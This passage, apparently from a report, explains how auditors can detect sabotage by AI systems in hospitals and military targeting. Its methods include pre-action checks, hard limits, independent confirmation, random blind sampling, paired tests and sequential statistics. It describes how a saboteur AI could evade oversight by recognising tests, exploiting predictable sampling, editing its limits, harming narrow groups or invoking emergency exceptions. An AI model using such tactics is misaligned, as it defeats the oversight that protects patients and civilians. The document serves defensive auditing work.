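Sampling and trend statistics detect sabotage only after outputs have accumulated. If an AI system's first harmful act is catastrophic, such as a missile strike, a reviewer who reads 2 percent of its outputs will probably not see it in time, and monthly error rates will rise only afterward. A person or device therefore has to check every potentially catastrophic act before it takes effect.

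Checking every case is practical only at the irreversible step. The imaginary headquarters scored earlier receives 1,000 target nominations a day and releases force 340 times. A half-hour check of every nomination would take 500 hours of work a day. The same check of every release would take 170 hours, the work of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The hospital group changes a dosing protocol only once every ten days, so a pharmacist could spend a whole day on each change. An intelligence summary needs the full check only when somebody proposes an irreversible action based on it.

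### What a clean record proves

A supplier might argue that a system with a long clean record doesn't need these checks. Suppose that each decision has the same unknown probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability of n clean decisions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

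(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is the zero-failure rule. After 300 clean trials, the failure probability could still be as high as 1 in 100. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and a single failure would raise the required number of trials to about 4.7 million.

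Even if all 13,000 American strikes on Iran had hit proper targets, the rule would have put only an upper limit of about 1 in 4,300 on the chance of a catastrophic error per strike. At 340 strikes a day, an error rate that high would produce a catastrophe every 13 days on average.

### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), applied this kind of reasoning to software such as an aircraft's flight controls. The usual requirement was a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. Software with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would fail about once in 10 billion hours. One copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, and testers running 10,000 copies at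 once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. By extrapolation, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required standard, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

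Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the system's probability of failing in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

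Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These programs failed often enough for joint failures to be measured, but the same test would take too long for very reliable programs. If joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

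The argument is weaker for systems that make decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that software handling one input a day could meet the same standard after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Changes to dosing protocols are similarly infrequent, and a language model can work through simulated cases quickly. But experts still have to determine the right answer to each case, which is slow.

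Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels that science can justify as "relatively modest". An auditor can accept both views. A hospital may be able to establish a failure bound of 1 in 1,000, which would be useful for a scan reader but far too weak for a system that releases missiles.

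### A system that behaves differently in tests

The zero-failure rule is valid only if the system behaves in use as it did in the trials. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

An AI saboteur that recognised every test could pass three million trials and still cause a catastrophe on its first day of use. It would be just as likely as an honest system to produce a clean record, so the record would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence for or against sabotage.

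The auditor gains only a little if the saboteur sometimes fails to recognize a test. Suppose it mistakes 1 test in 100 for real use and behaves as it would in real use only in those tests. Three million trials then provide only as much evidence as 30,000 would, and the bound weakens from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The auditor can't calculate even this weaker bound without knowing how often the system is fooled. If the saboteur is waiting for a particular event, such as the outbreak of a war, tests that don't convincingly imitate that event provide no evidence of how it will act when the event occurs.

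The alternative is to build safeguards that work even if the AI is a saboteur.

### Fixed limits outside the AI's reach

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. Many modern pumps store a library of dose limits. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but the pump won't run above a hard limit. If an AI orders ten times the normal dose of a sedative, a hard limit will block the overdose, however persuasive the AI's reasons are. This protection depends on the AI being unable to change the library. An AI that drafts the hospital's updates to the library could raise the limit first and order the overdose a week later.

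A hard limit lowers ρ, the most harm that one output can do. If the limit is twice the normal dose, a saboteur can still order 1.9 times that dose, or give slightly too much to hundreds of patients. The limit then turns concentrated sabotage into diffuse sabotage, which leaves time for statistical detection.

A military equivalent is a no-strike list that the weapon-release software checks directly and the targeting AI can't edit. The list protects only what people put on it, so it would have protected the school in Minab only if somebody had listed the building as a school.

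The 1968 numerical safety criteria for American nuclear weapons show how much protection fixed barriers can provide. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance that a malfunction causes a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. Trials could not establish the first figure, because the zero-failure rule would require three billion weapon lifetimes without a failure.

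Nuclear weapon designers put several barriers in series. Strong links block the electrical path to the detonators until they receive a specific signal. Weak links are parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. In a simplified example, if three barriers each fail once in 1,000 accidents, independently of one another, all three fail together once in a billion. To support the 1-in-1,000 figure for each barrier, testers need only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

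Butler and Finelli rejected this multiplication for software. They thought it reasonable, though impossible to prove, for physical parts with separate housings and power supplies. A hospital therefore can't get a one-in-a-billion guarantee by asking three language models to approve the same dose.

The nuclear criteria also cover malfunctions rather than orders. A weapon that receives valid arming signals is designed to detonate, so an AI that misled people into sending those signals would defeat the purpose of the barriers without breaking any of them.

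### Two independent people

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. In hospitals, two nurses often verify the drug, the dose and the patient before one of them gives a high-risk medicine such as chemotherapy.

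Two-person rules were created to protect against one person who is careless, corrupt or unwell. They do much less against an AI that has given both people the same false information. Launch officers, for example, check that an order is authentic, but they can't check whether the warning that led to it was true.

Hospitals have studied their version of the rule, double-checking, far more openly than armed forces have, but the evidence that it works is weak. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found three good-quality studies. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses carried out the checks, which ranged from about half to almost all of the required occasions. An older comparison,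 cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, but the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks for so many medicines. She and her colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, having one made no difference to the error rate. But only 1 percent of the required checks were independent. In 93 percent, the nurses shared information during the check, for example by naming the drug before the second nurse had looked. The study is therefore good evidence against double checks as nurses usually perform them, but it provides almost no evidence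 about independent checks.

She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not rise. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it can't settle the question for a rare catastrophe. Even if no child had suffered a fatal dosing error, the zero-failure rule would only put the risk below about 1 in 1,500 per child.

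Double-checking does better in experiments with planted errors. In Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), nurses who double-checked found more errors, though they still missed many. Westbrook's group then ran a simulation with 82 nurses in which the second check was independent. The table compares the simulation's results with the share of errors two nurses would catch if each did as well as a nurse working alone and their misses were unrelated.

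| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Caught with independent double checks | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Adding a second nurse produced about half of the improvement expected from simple multiplication. Westbrook attributes the shortfall to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share a task. Experienced nurses came close to the expected improvement, while less experienced nurses showed none. Double-checking also added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

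The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* responded to the 2019 review by recommending judicious use of independent double checks. This is the better reading of the evidence for guarding against concentrated sabotage. A hospital that requires thousands of second checks a day will mostly get hurried checks that staff do together. If it requires them only for a few dangerous decisions, it can assign experienced staff and have them work separately.

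In English hospitals, by contrast, double checks are widespread even though regulations require them only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations, according to *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026).

### Confirmation from a separate source

Two nurses who calculate a child's dose separately will both arrive at the same overdose if an AI has entered the child's weight as 30 kilograms instead of 13, and their agreement will make the dose look safer. Weighing the child again would expose the error.

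In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Ground radar, which was independent of the satellites, later showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had misled the satellites' sensors. A second officer looking at the same satellite display would have seen the same false report, so he would not have provided an independent check.

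Adding officers helps less when they all check targets against the same source. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 false targets, 100 of which come from errors in a database that both use for checking. Both officers miss those 100, and each independently misses 20 percent of the other 900. Together they let through 100 + 36 = 136 false targets. A third officer with the same database would cut the number to 107, and more officers using it could not cut the number below 100. But if the third officer instead used a fresh satellite image and missed 20 percent of false targets of every kind, only 27 would get through.

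An auditor can test for independence by tracing each piece of evidence back to its origin. Two reports based on the same intercepted call count as one source. A new image is not independent if the suspect AI selects it or writes the description the officer reads. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship stopped only after officials went back to the intelligence behind the chatbot's report.

### Delay and reversibility

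When nobody can check a decision immediately, delaying it can allow time for a check. A hospital could hold every change to a dosing protocol for 24 hours and then introduce it at one site. In the earlier blood-thinner example, trying the altered protocol at one of the ten hospitals first would have exposed about 130 patients instead of 1,300 and caused one extra bleed instead of 13. One extra bleed is too few to reveal the sabotage, so a pharmacist still has to read the change during the 24-hour hold.

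Doctors can also choose treatments they can stop. A blood thinner that wears off within hours of stopping the infusion gives them more time to discover an error than one that lasts for days.

A drone can circle while an analyst obtains a new image, and some cruise missiles can change targets in flight, but no one can recall a ballistic missile. Commanders should therefore allow more time for checking before they launch a weapon they can't redirect or recall. Unless the plan depends on surprise, a strike on a building can often wait, because the building will usually still be there the next day.

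### What American rules require of human judgment

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping the 2012 version's wording on human judgment without resolving its ambiguity. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official who said that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

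The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to include software that only nominates targets, although a false nomination can kill as many people as a faulty weapon. The Department of Defense also excluded autonomous cyber capabilities, so the directive wouldn't cover AI agents that attack computer networks.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised a separate document, its doctrine on choosing targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text says humans currently initiate actions and describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements don't conflict yet,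 because the doctrine is describing a possible future. But monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval when the action takes seconds.

The directive's 2023 wording may be changing too. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, says that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the directive's central phrase into law by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment".

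The published commitments on nuclear launch are stricter. Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. A December 2024 law made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out those decisions. A new administration can replace the review on its own but needs Congress to change the law.

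The word "informing" matters most for sabotage, because requiring the president to give the order personally is a poor safeguard if the president's only information about an incoming attack is an AI's summary.

### The cost of false alarms and delay

Suppose one strike in a million is sabotaged, and a guard wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest. At 340 strikes a day, officers would face three or four false alarms a day and one real case about every eight years. They would see roughly 10,000 false alarms for each real case, and might well have learned to override the guard by the time one came.

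Checks also take time when they raise no alarm. Suppose one strike in a million is sabotaged, a sabotaged strike would kill 150 civilians, and the check catches 80 percent of such strikes. Checking then saves an average of one life for every 8,300 checks. If the delay causes one death in every 1,000 checks, it causes about eight deaths for each life saved. If one strike in 10,000 is sabotaged, checking saves one life for every 83 checks and is clearly worthwhile. Nobody knows the true rate, so a commander has to judge how much delay to accept for protection against sabotage that may never happen.

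In medicine, according to Westbrook, a second check takes six to nine minutes, not counting the time spent finding a second nurse, and may delay pain relief or urgent antibiotics. During a cardiac arrest, a delay that long could be fatal. A hospital can do this check in advance by stocking emergency drugs in fixed, pre-checked doses.

There may be even less time during an attack. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second, detected 15 kilometres away, arrives in 50 seconds. Directive 3000.09 therefore exempts some human-supervised defensive systems from the senior review required for other autonomous weapons. Delay in approving equipment also carries risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 directing commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The memo speeds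 up approvals but doesn't change the rules for using the systems.

Any exception for emergencies gives a saboteur a way to avoid the check. An AI that sorts patients or reports incoming threats could label an ordinary case as urgent so that staff skip it. Staff should declare an emergency only on evidence the AI doesn't control, such as a bedside heart monitor or a separate radar. They should also log every skipped check and review it the same day, since a saboteur who uses the exception unnoticed can use it again.

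## Sampling routine outputs for small, systematic harm

Checks before each irreversible act leave most of an AI system's output unexamined. The hospital group's scan reader produces 200 reports a day, and the hospitals can't pay a second radiologist to reread every scan. To find out whether the system is doing slightly worse than it could, an auditor can draw a random sample of reports, have experts review them blind, compare the error rate with the honest baseline, and apply a decision rule written down beforehand.

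### Drawing the sample

The auditor should draw the sample only after the AI has produced its reports. If the AI could predict which ones would be checked, it could do honest work on those and sabotage the rest. The auditor should therefore store each day's reports where the AI can't change them and pick from them using random numbers generated outside its reach. Checking every fiftieth report would be predictable, and checking those in which the AI expressed low confidence would be worse, because the AI could then choose which reports are checked.

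Every report needs a chance of being selected, and reviewers have to finish the ones selected. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O’Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a programme at Canadian outpatient clinics in which software picked earlier radiology reports at random, but only from patients who had come back for a similar examination. Reports on patients who never returned could not be selected. The radiologists left 24 percent of the 2,241 selected cases unreviewed, and one radiologist skipped 74 percent of theirs. Sometimes the old images or reports were missing, and postponed reviews were awkward to find again.

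Skipped reviews could hide all the harm. Suppose reviewers skip a quarter of the sampled cases, and the AI misses a finding in 8 percent of those but in 4 percent of the cases they complete. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent, but the audit would measure only 4 percent. The auditor should get the missing reviews completed rather than replace them with easier cases.

### Reviewing without seeing the answer

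The Canadian reviewers read the original report while judging it, and found clinically significant errors in 0.6 percent of cases. Studies in which radiologists read scans without seeing each other's answers have found disagreement rates of up to 30 percent. O'Keeffe and colleagues point out that those studies include more abnormal scans, which leave more to disagree about, but some researchers also attribute the gap partly to radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues. Automation bias could similarly reduce the number of errors reported in an AI audit. The reviewer should therefore record their own reading of the scan before seeing the AI's report.

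Reviewers shouldn't know what happened to the patient. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions out of 10. The descriptions were identical except for a final sentence about the outcome. Decisions averaged 6.26 when the outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad. If several deaths prompted the audit, the auditor should remove the outcomes from those patients' records and mix the records with ordinary cases.

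### How many cases to review

Let p₀ be the honest miss rate and p₁ the rate that the auditor wants to detect. In a sample of n cases, the observed rate varies by chance around the true one, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The alarm limit has to be far enough above p₀ that honest systems seldom cross it, and far enough below p₁ that saboteurs usually do. For 5 percent false positives and 80 percent power, those distances are 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. Setting the two distances equal to the gap between the rates gives

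n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The auditor needs about 2,560 cases to detect a rise from 4 percent to 5 percent with a one-sided test, which is suitable because an auditor looking for sabotage is interested only in a rise. *One-Sample Proportion Calculator* uses the same formula for a two-sided test, which also checks for a fall in the rate and would need about 3,220 cases. Detecting a rise half as large, from 4 to 4.5 percent, takes about 9,900 cases with the one-sided test, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates.

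The figure of 2,560 assumes that the auditor knows the baseline exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from a second sample, such as the output of a trusted system on similar cases, both rates vary by chance. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, the number of cases in each group becomes

n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

This comes to about 5,300 in each group, or 10,600 reviews in all.

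The scan reader produces 2,560 reports in 13 days, but there are too few reviewers to check them that quickly. The Canadian programme asked each radiologist for four to ten reviews a day. At that pace, ten radiologists would need 26 to 64 working days. But a one-percentage-point rise in the miss rate would mean 730 more missed findings a year among the system's 73,000 reports.

Before the review starts, the auditor writes down what counts as a miss, how many cases the reviewers will read and how many misses will raise the alarm. In 2,560 cases, an honest system would average 102 misses and the saboteur 128. Setting the alarm at 120 or more misses keeps the false positive rate just under 5 percent and catches the saboteur about 78 percent of the time. If the auditor saw 117 misses and then lowered the limit, or kept adding cases until the count looked bad, the false positive rate would be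 much higher. The limit of 120 is valid for checking the count once, and repeated checks need different limits.

### Harm that falls on a few patients

A saboteur might harm only one kind of patient. If all the extra misses fall on one twentieth of the patients, the system has to raise that group's miss rate from 4 to 24 percent to raise the overall rate from 4 to 5 percent. An auditor who looks only at the overall rate still needs 2,560 cases to detect the increase.

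An auditor who knew which group to examine would need very few cases. The formula gives 12, but it relies on a normal approximation that is poor for such small samples. Under the exact binomial distribution, an alarm triggered by two misses in 12 cases would wrongly flag an honest system 8 percent of the time. The smallest sample that meets both targets is 17 cases, with an alarm triggered by three misses. That test flags an honest system 3 percent of the time and the saboteur 81 percent of the time.

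The auditor rarely knows in advance which group is being harmed, but can use stratified sampling, which means dividing patients into groups, or strata, and reviewing a fixed number from each. The strata can be based on features such as age, ethnicity, hospital or type of scanner, and should include any group that someone might want to harm.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If the auditor ran the 17-case test on 20 groups, an honest system would set off at least one alarm 44 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent by dividing that 5 percent among the groups. The table shows the smallest samples that, with this correction, have 80 percent power to detect a group whose miss rate has risen from 4 to 24 percent.

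| Groups tested | Cases in each group | Misses that raise an alarm | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 | 640 |
| 400 | 46 | 9 | 18,400 |

The number of cases needed per group grows slowly as groups are added, so most of the extra reviews come from having more groups. Compared with the overall test, 20 groups need a quarter as many reviews and 400 groups need seven times as many.

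The auditor can avoid most of that burden by first searching for the affected group and then testing it on new cases. A random sample of 2,560 patients would include about 128 from the affected twentieth, and the system would miss about 31 of them, compared with the 5 expected from an honest system. The auditor can sort this sample in any number of ways, choose the group that looks worst, and test only that group on 17 new cases. The test needs no correction because the new cases were not used to choose the group.

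Sorting by one feature at a time may not be enough. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on invented psychiatric cases that varied only in the patient's stated identity. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed anorexia in 29.8 percent of men and 17.5 percent of women. Among Latin American patients the pattern reversed, and the models diagnosed anorexia in 7 of 720 cases for men and 99 of 720 for women. An auditor who compared only men with women would have concluded that the models diagnosed anorexia more readily in men, and missed that they almost never did so in Latin American men.

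Each group also needs its own baseline. If one group's scans are so hard to read that an honest system misses 10 percent of them, the 32-case test will wrongly flag that group 9 percent of the time. Stratification also can't single out a group that the auditor didn't define. The plain random sample is still useful because harm to any group raises the total.

### Paired testing

In a paired test, the auditor gives the system two inputs that differ only in a feature that shouldn't affect the answer. The auditor might submit the same chest scan under two patients' names. A military headquarters could submit the same request for spare parts from a Polish battalion and from an American one with identical equipment.

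The auditor compares the two answers with each other, so she doesn't need to know the right one. Both answers concern the same case, so hard cases don't distort the result. She counts only the pairs in which one answer is worse, because ties don't show which version the system favours. If the feature made no difference, each version would get the worse answer in about half of those pairs. With ten such pairs, the chance that the Polish battalion would get the worse answer in nine or more would then be 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent.

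Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor has to run each version several times. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* ran every prompt 25 times in its evaluation of Chinese models. The order of the inputs can also matter. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) asked a model to choose between two patients with equal clinical need in 30,618 comparisons, and adjusted for which patient came first. If the system may be a saboteur, the auditor should also send the two versions through the ordinary queue days apart, because identical cases arriving together would look like a test.

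The feature changed in a paired test must be irrelevant to the correct output. Age and sex affect the probability of many diseases, and the significance of a missile test depends on which country conducts it. A paired test also can't detect a system that harms everyone equally.

A difference between the two versions is weak evidence of sabotage, because ordinary models often fail these tests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's identity. All nine treated some groups differently. McCalla and colleagues found that all ten of their configurations diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white ones, and they note that they can't determine why from their study design. An auditor should run the same pairs through models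 from other developers to check whether the suspect system's gap is unusual.

### Political terms and insecure code

The clearest public example of a paired test that resembles a search for sabotage is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity vendor, gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a language model made in China. It added irrelevant phrases about who the code was for, such as a financial institution or a group run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations and collected 30,250 responses.

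With no added phrase, 19 percent of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe security flaws. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws, though the two requests differed in more than one way.

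The Tibet figure is not conclusive on its own. Each configuration produced 250 responses. If the responses were independent, a rise this large would occur by chance about once in 70 comparisons, so one or two of the 120 added phrases should show such a rise even if none had any effect. CrowdStrike calls several of the differences statistically significant but mentions no correction for testing so many phrases. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the phrases that stood out concerned subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

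A language model scored the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy in the 85 responses that a person also scored. The report doesn't say whether anyone removed the political terms before scoring. If the scoring model could see them, its own bias may have contributed to the gap.

The experiment also doesn't show intent. CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the government's line may have taught it to associate these words with something bad, which affected its work in general. CrowdStrike also had a commercial interest in publicising a new security risk. Its figures give a buyer good reason to run similar pairs on its own tasks, but they don't establish sabotage by the model or its developer.

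### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers often disagree about whether an intelligence summary gave too little weight to a report, and they have nothing comparable to the biopsy that can settle whether a scan reader missed a cancer. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people rated 64 mock intelligence reports against a rubric based on ICD 203, the American directive on analytic standards. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of one person's ratings was 0.366. Averaging three people's ratings raised it to 0.608. The raters were humanities postgraduates with two hours of training. Professional analysts might agree more often, although real reports would also be harder to judge.

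Disagreement between raters makes small changes in quality harder to see. The number of reports needed to detect a given drop in the average score is inversely proportional to the reliability of the ratings. If 1,000 reports would be enough with perfect ratings, the auditor needs about 2,700 with one rater per report, or about 1,600 with three. Using three raters takes about 4,900 ratings in total, so when reviewers' time is scarce, it is more efficient to cover more reports with one rater each. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, which makes sense for judging an individual report.

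If reviewers mark each summary as acceptable or not, their mistakes distort the measured error rate, as automated graders' mistakes do. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, allowed for such mistakes when they calculated the power of a clinical trial, and the same method works here. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of bad summaries and wrongly reject 5 percent of good ones. A true rate of 4 percent then looks like 8 percent, and a true rate of 5 percent looks like 8.75 percent. The gap between the two rates is smaller and the chance variation is greater, so the required sample rises from 2,560 to about 8,300. If the auditor has to estimate the baseline with the same reviewers, the required sample rises from 5,300 to about 16,900 in each group.

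A slight change in the reviewers' strictness can do more damage to the audit than the loss of statistical power. If reviewers began to reject 6 percent of good summaries instead of 5, an honest system's observed error rate would rise to almost 9 percent, higher than the saboteur's 8.75. The auditor can protect against this by mixing current summaries with older trusted ones and not telling reviewers which are which, so that any change in strictness affects both. But if each review took an hour, the two groups of 16,900 summaries would occupy about 19 analysts for a year.

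Auditors should therefore try to reduce disagreement between reviewers before they enlarge the sample. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped one criterion, on the use of visual information, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have achieved. Having a second person review some of the cases shows how much reviewers disagree. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for auditing English hospitals, included a second review for a fifth of its 4,000 patient records.

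### Finding what a summary leaves out

A saboteur that writes intelligence summaries could do most of its harm by leaving out facts. A reviewer can check a false statement against its source, but as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, an omitted fact leaves nothing in the text to check. A reviewer who compares the summary with its sources therefore also has to decide what it should have included.

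AI summaries of patient charts often leave things out even without sabotage. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 such summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. Lin and colleagues built a system that learned from thousands of older hospital summaries which sentences in a patient's notes doctors tend to include. It then looks for similar sentences that are missing from an AI summary. They tested it on 25 hospital stays and showed two clinicians ten possible omissions from each summary. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250, but both confirmed only 71. The baseline was therefore 5.6 omissions per summary if one clinician's opinion was enough, or 2.8 if both had to agree.

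An intelligence agency could train a similar tool on summaries that its analysts wrote before they used AI, which the suspect system would not have influenced. But the tool would be weakest on unprecedented events, because it would learn what analysts used to consider important.

A summary can also look complete when it isn't. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared AI situation reports on disasters with reports by humanitarian organisations. On Cyclone Idai, the best AI reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the human ones, according to one AI judge. Across three disasters, the AI reports reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0 percent of the official figures published the same day. A reviewer who checked only for the expected headings would have passed many of these reports. But most of the official figures were missing from the social media posts the AI worked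 from, so a reviewer who compared the reports with the official record might have blamed the AI for omitting facts it never received. The auditor therefore has to keep a copy of exactly what the system was given.

Paired testing avoids much of the disagreement about which facts matter. Before the test, analysts agree on a fact that any competent summary must mention, such as a warning that a source has been unreliable. The auditor inserts it into two sets of documents that differ only in the nationality of the unit concerned, and a checker records whether each summary mentions it. If an honest system omits such facts 4 percent of the time and a saboteur omits them 24 percent of the time for one country's units, 17 trials on those units would usually be enough to expose the saboteur.

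## Monitoring error rates over time

A review of 2,560 cases covers a single period. A system that behaved well during the review could start missing more cancers a week later, so the auditor has to keep checking for as long as the hospital uses it. Repeating the same test every month would produce too many false alarms. Sequential tests avoid this because their limits account for a check after every case.

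### Why repeated tests give false alarms

If the auditor tests each month's cases separately, with a false positive rate of 5 percent, an honest system has a 46 percent chance of failing at least one test in the first year and a 95 percent chance of failing at least one in the first five years.

Pooling all the cases so far before each test makes false alarms less likely, because successive totals share most of their data. But the chance of a false alarm is still about 17 percent after ten equally spaced tests, and it approaches 100 percent if the auditor never stops testing. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) similarly warns that anyone who tests an ordinary doctor often enough will eventually get an odd result by chance.

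A Bonferroni correction for 60 monthly tests would leave each test with little power, and the auditor would have to decide in advance when to stop.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War, when American factories needed to inspect weapons quickly. An auditor using the test updates the likelihood ratio for all the cases so far after each new case, then flags the system, clears it or reviews another case.

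The test compares two error rates that the auditor chooses beforehand, in this example an honest rate of 4 percent and a suspected rate of 8 percent. An error is twice as probable at the suspected rate (8/4), and a correct answer is 0.958 times as probable (92/96). Adding the logarithms of these ratios is easier than multiplying the ratios, so each error adds log 2 = 0.693 to a running total, and each correct answer subtracts 0.043.

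If α is the false positive rate and 1 − β is the power, Wald's limits are:

- flag the system when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α);
- clear it when the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)).

For 1 percent false positives and 90 percent power, the limits are log 90 = 4.5 and log(0.10/0.99) = −2.3.

The upper limit works however often the auditor checks the total. Any series of cases that takes the total to 4.5 is at least 90 times as probable at the suspected rate as at the honest rate, so a flag is at least 90 times as probable for a saboteur as for an honest system. Since a saboteur's chance of being flagged can't exceed 100 percent, an honest system's chance can't exceed 1 in 90.

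If the true error rate is 8 percent, the total rises by an average of 0.08 × 0.693 − 0.92 × 0.0426, or about 0.0163 per case. It ends near 4.5 in 90 percent of tests and near −2.3 in the other 10 percent, for an average of 3.8. Dividing 3.8 by 0.0163 gives an average test length of about 230 cases. This is Wald's approximation, which ignores the small jump past the limit on the last case. For an honest system, the test takes about 170 cases on average. A review of fixed size would need about 400 to achieve the same rates of false alarms and missed detections.

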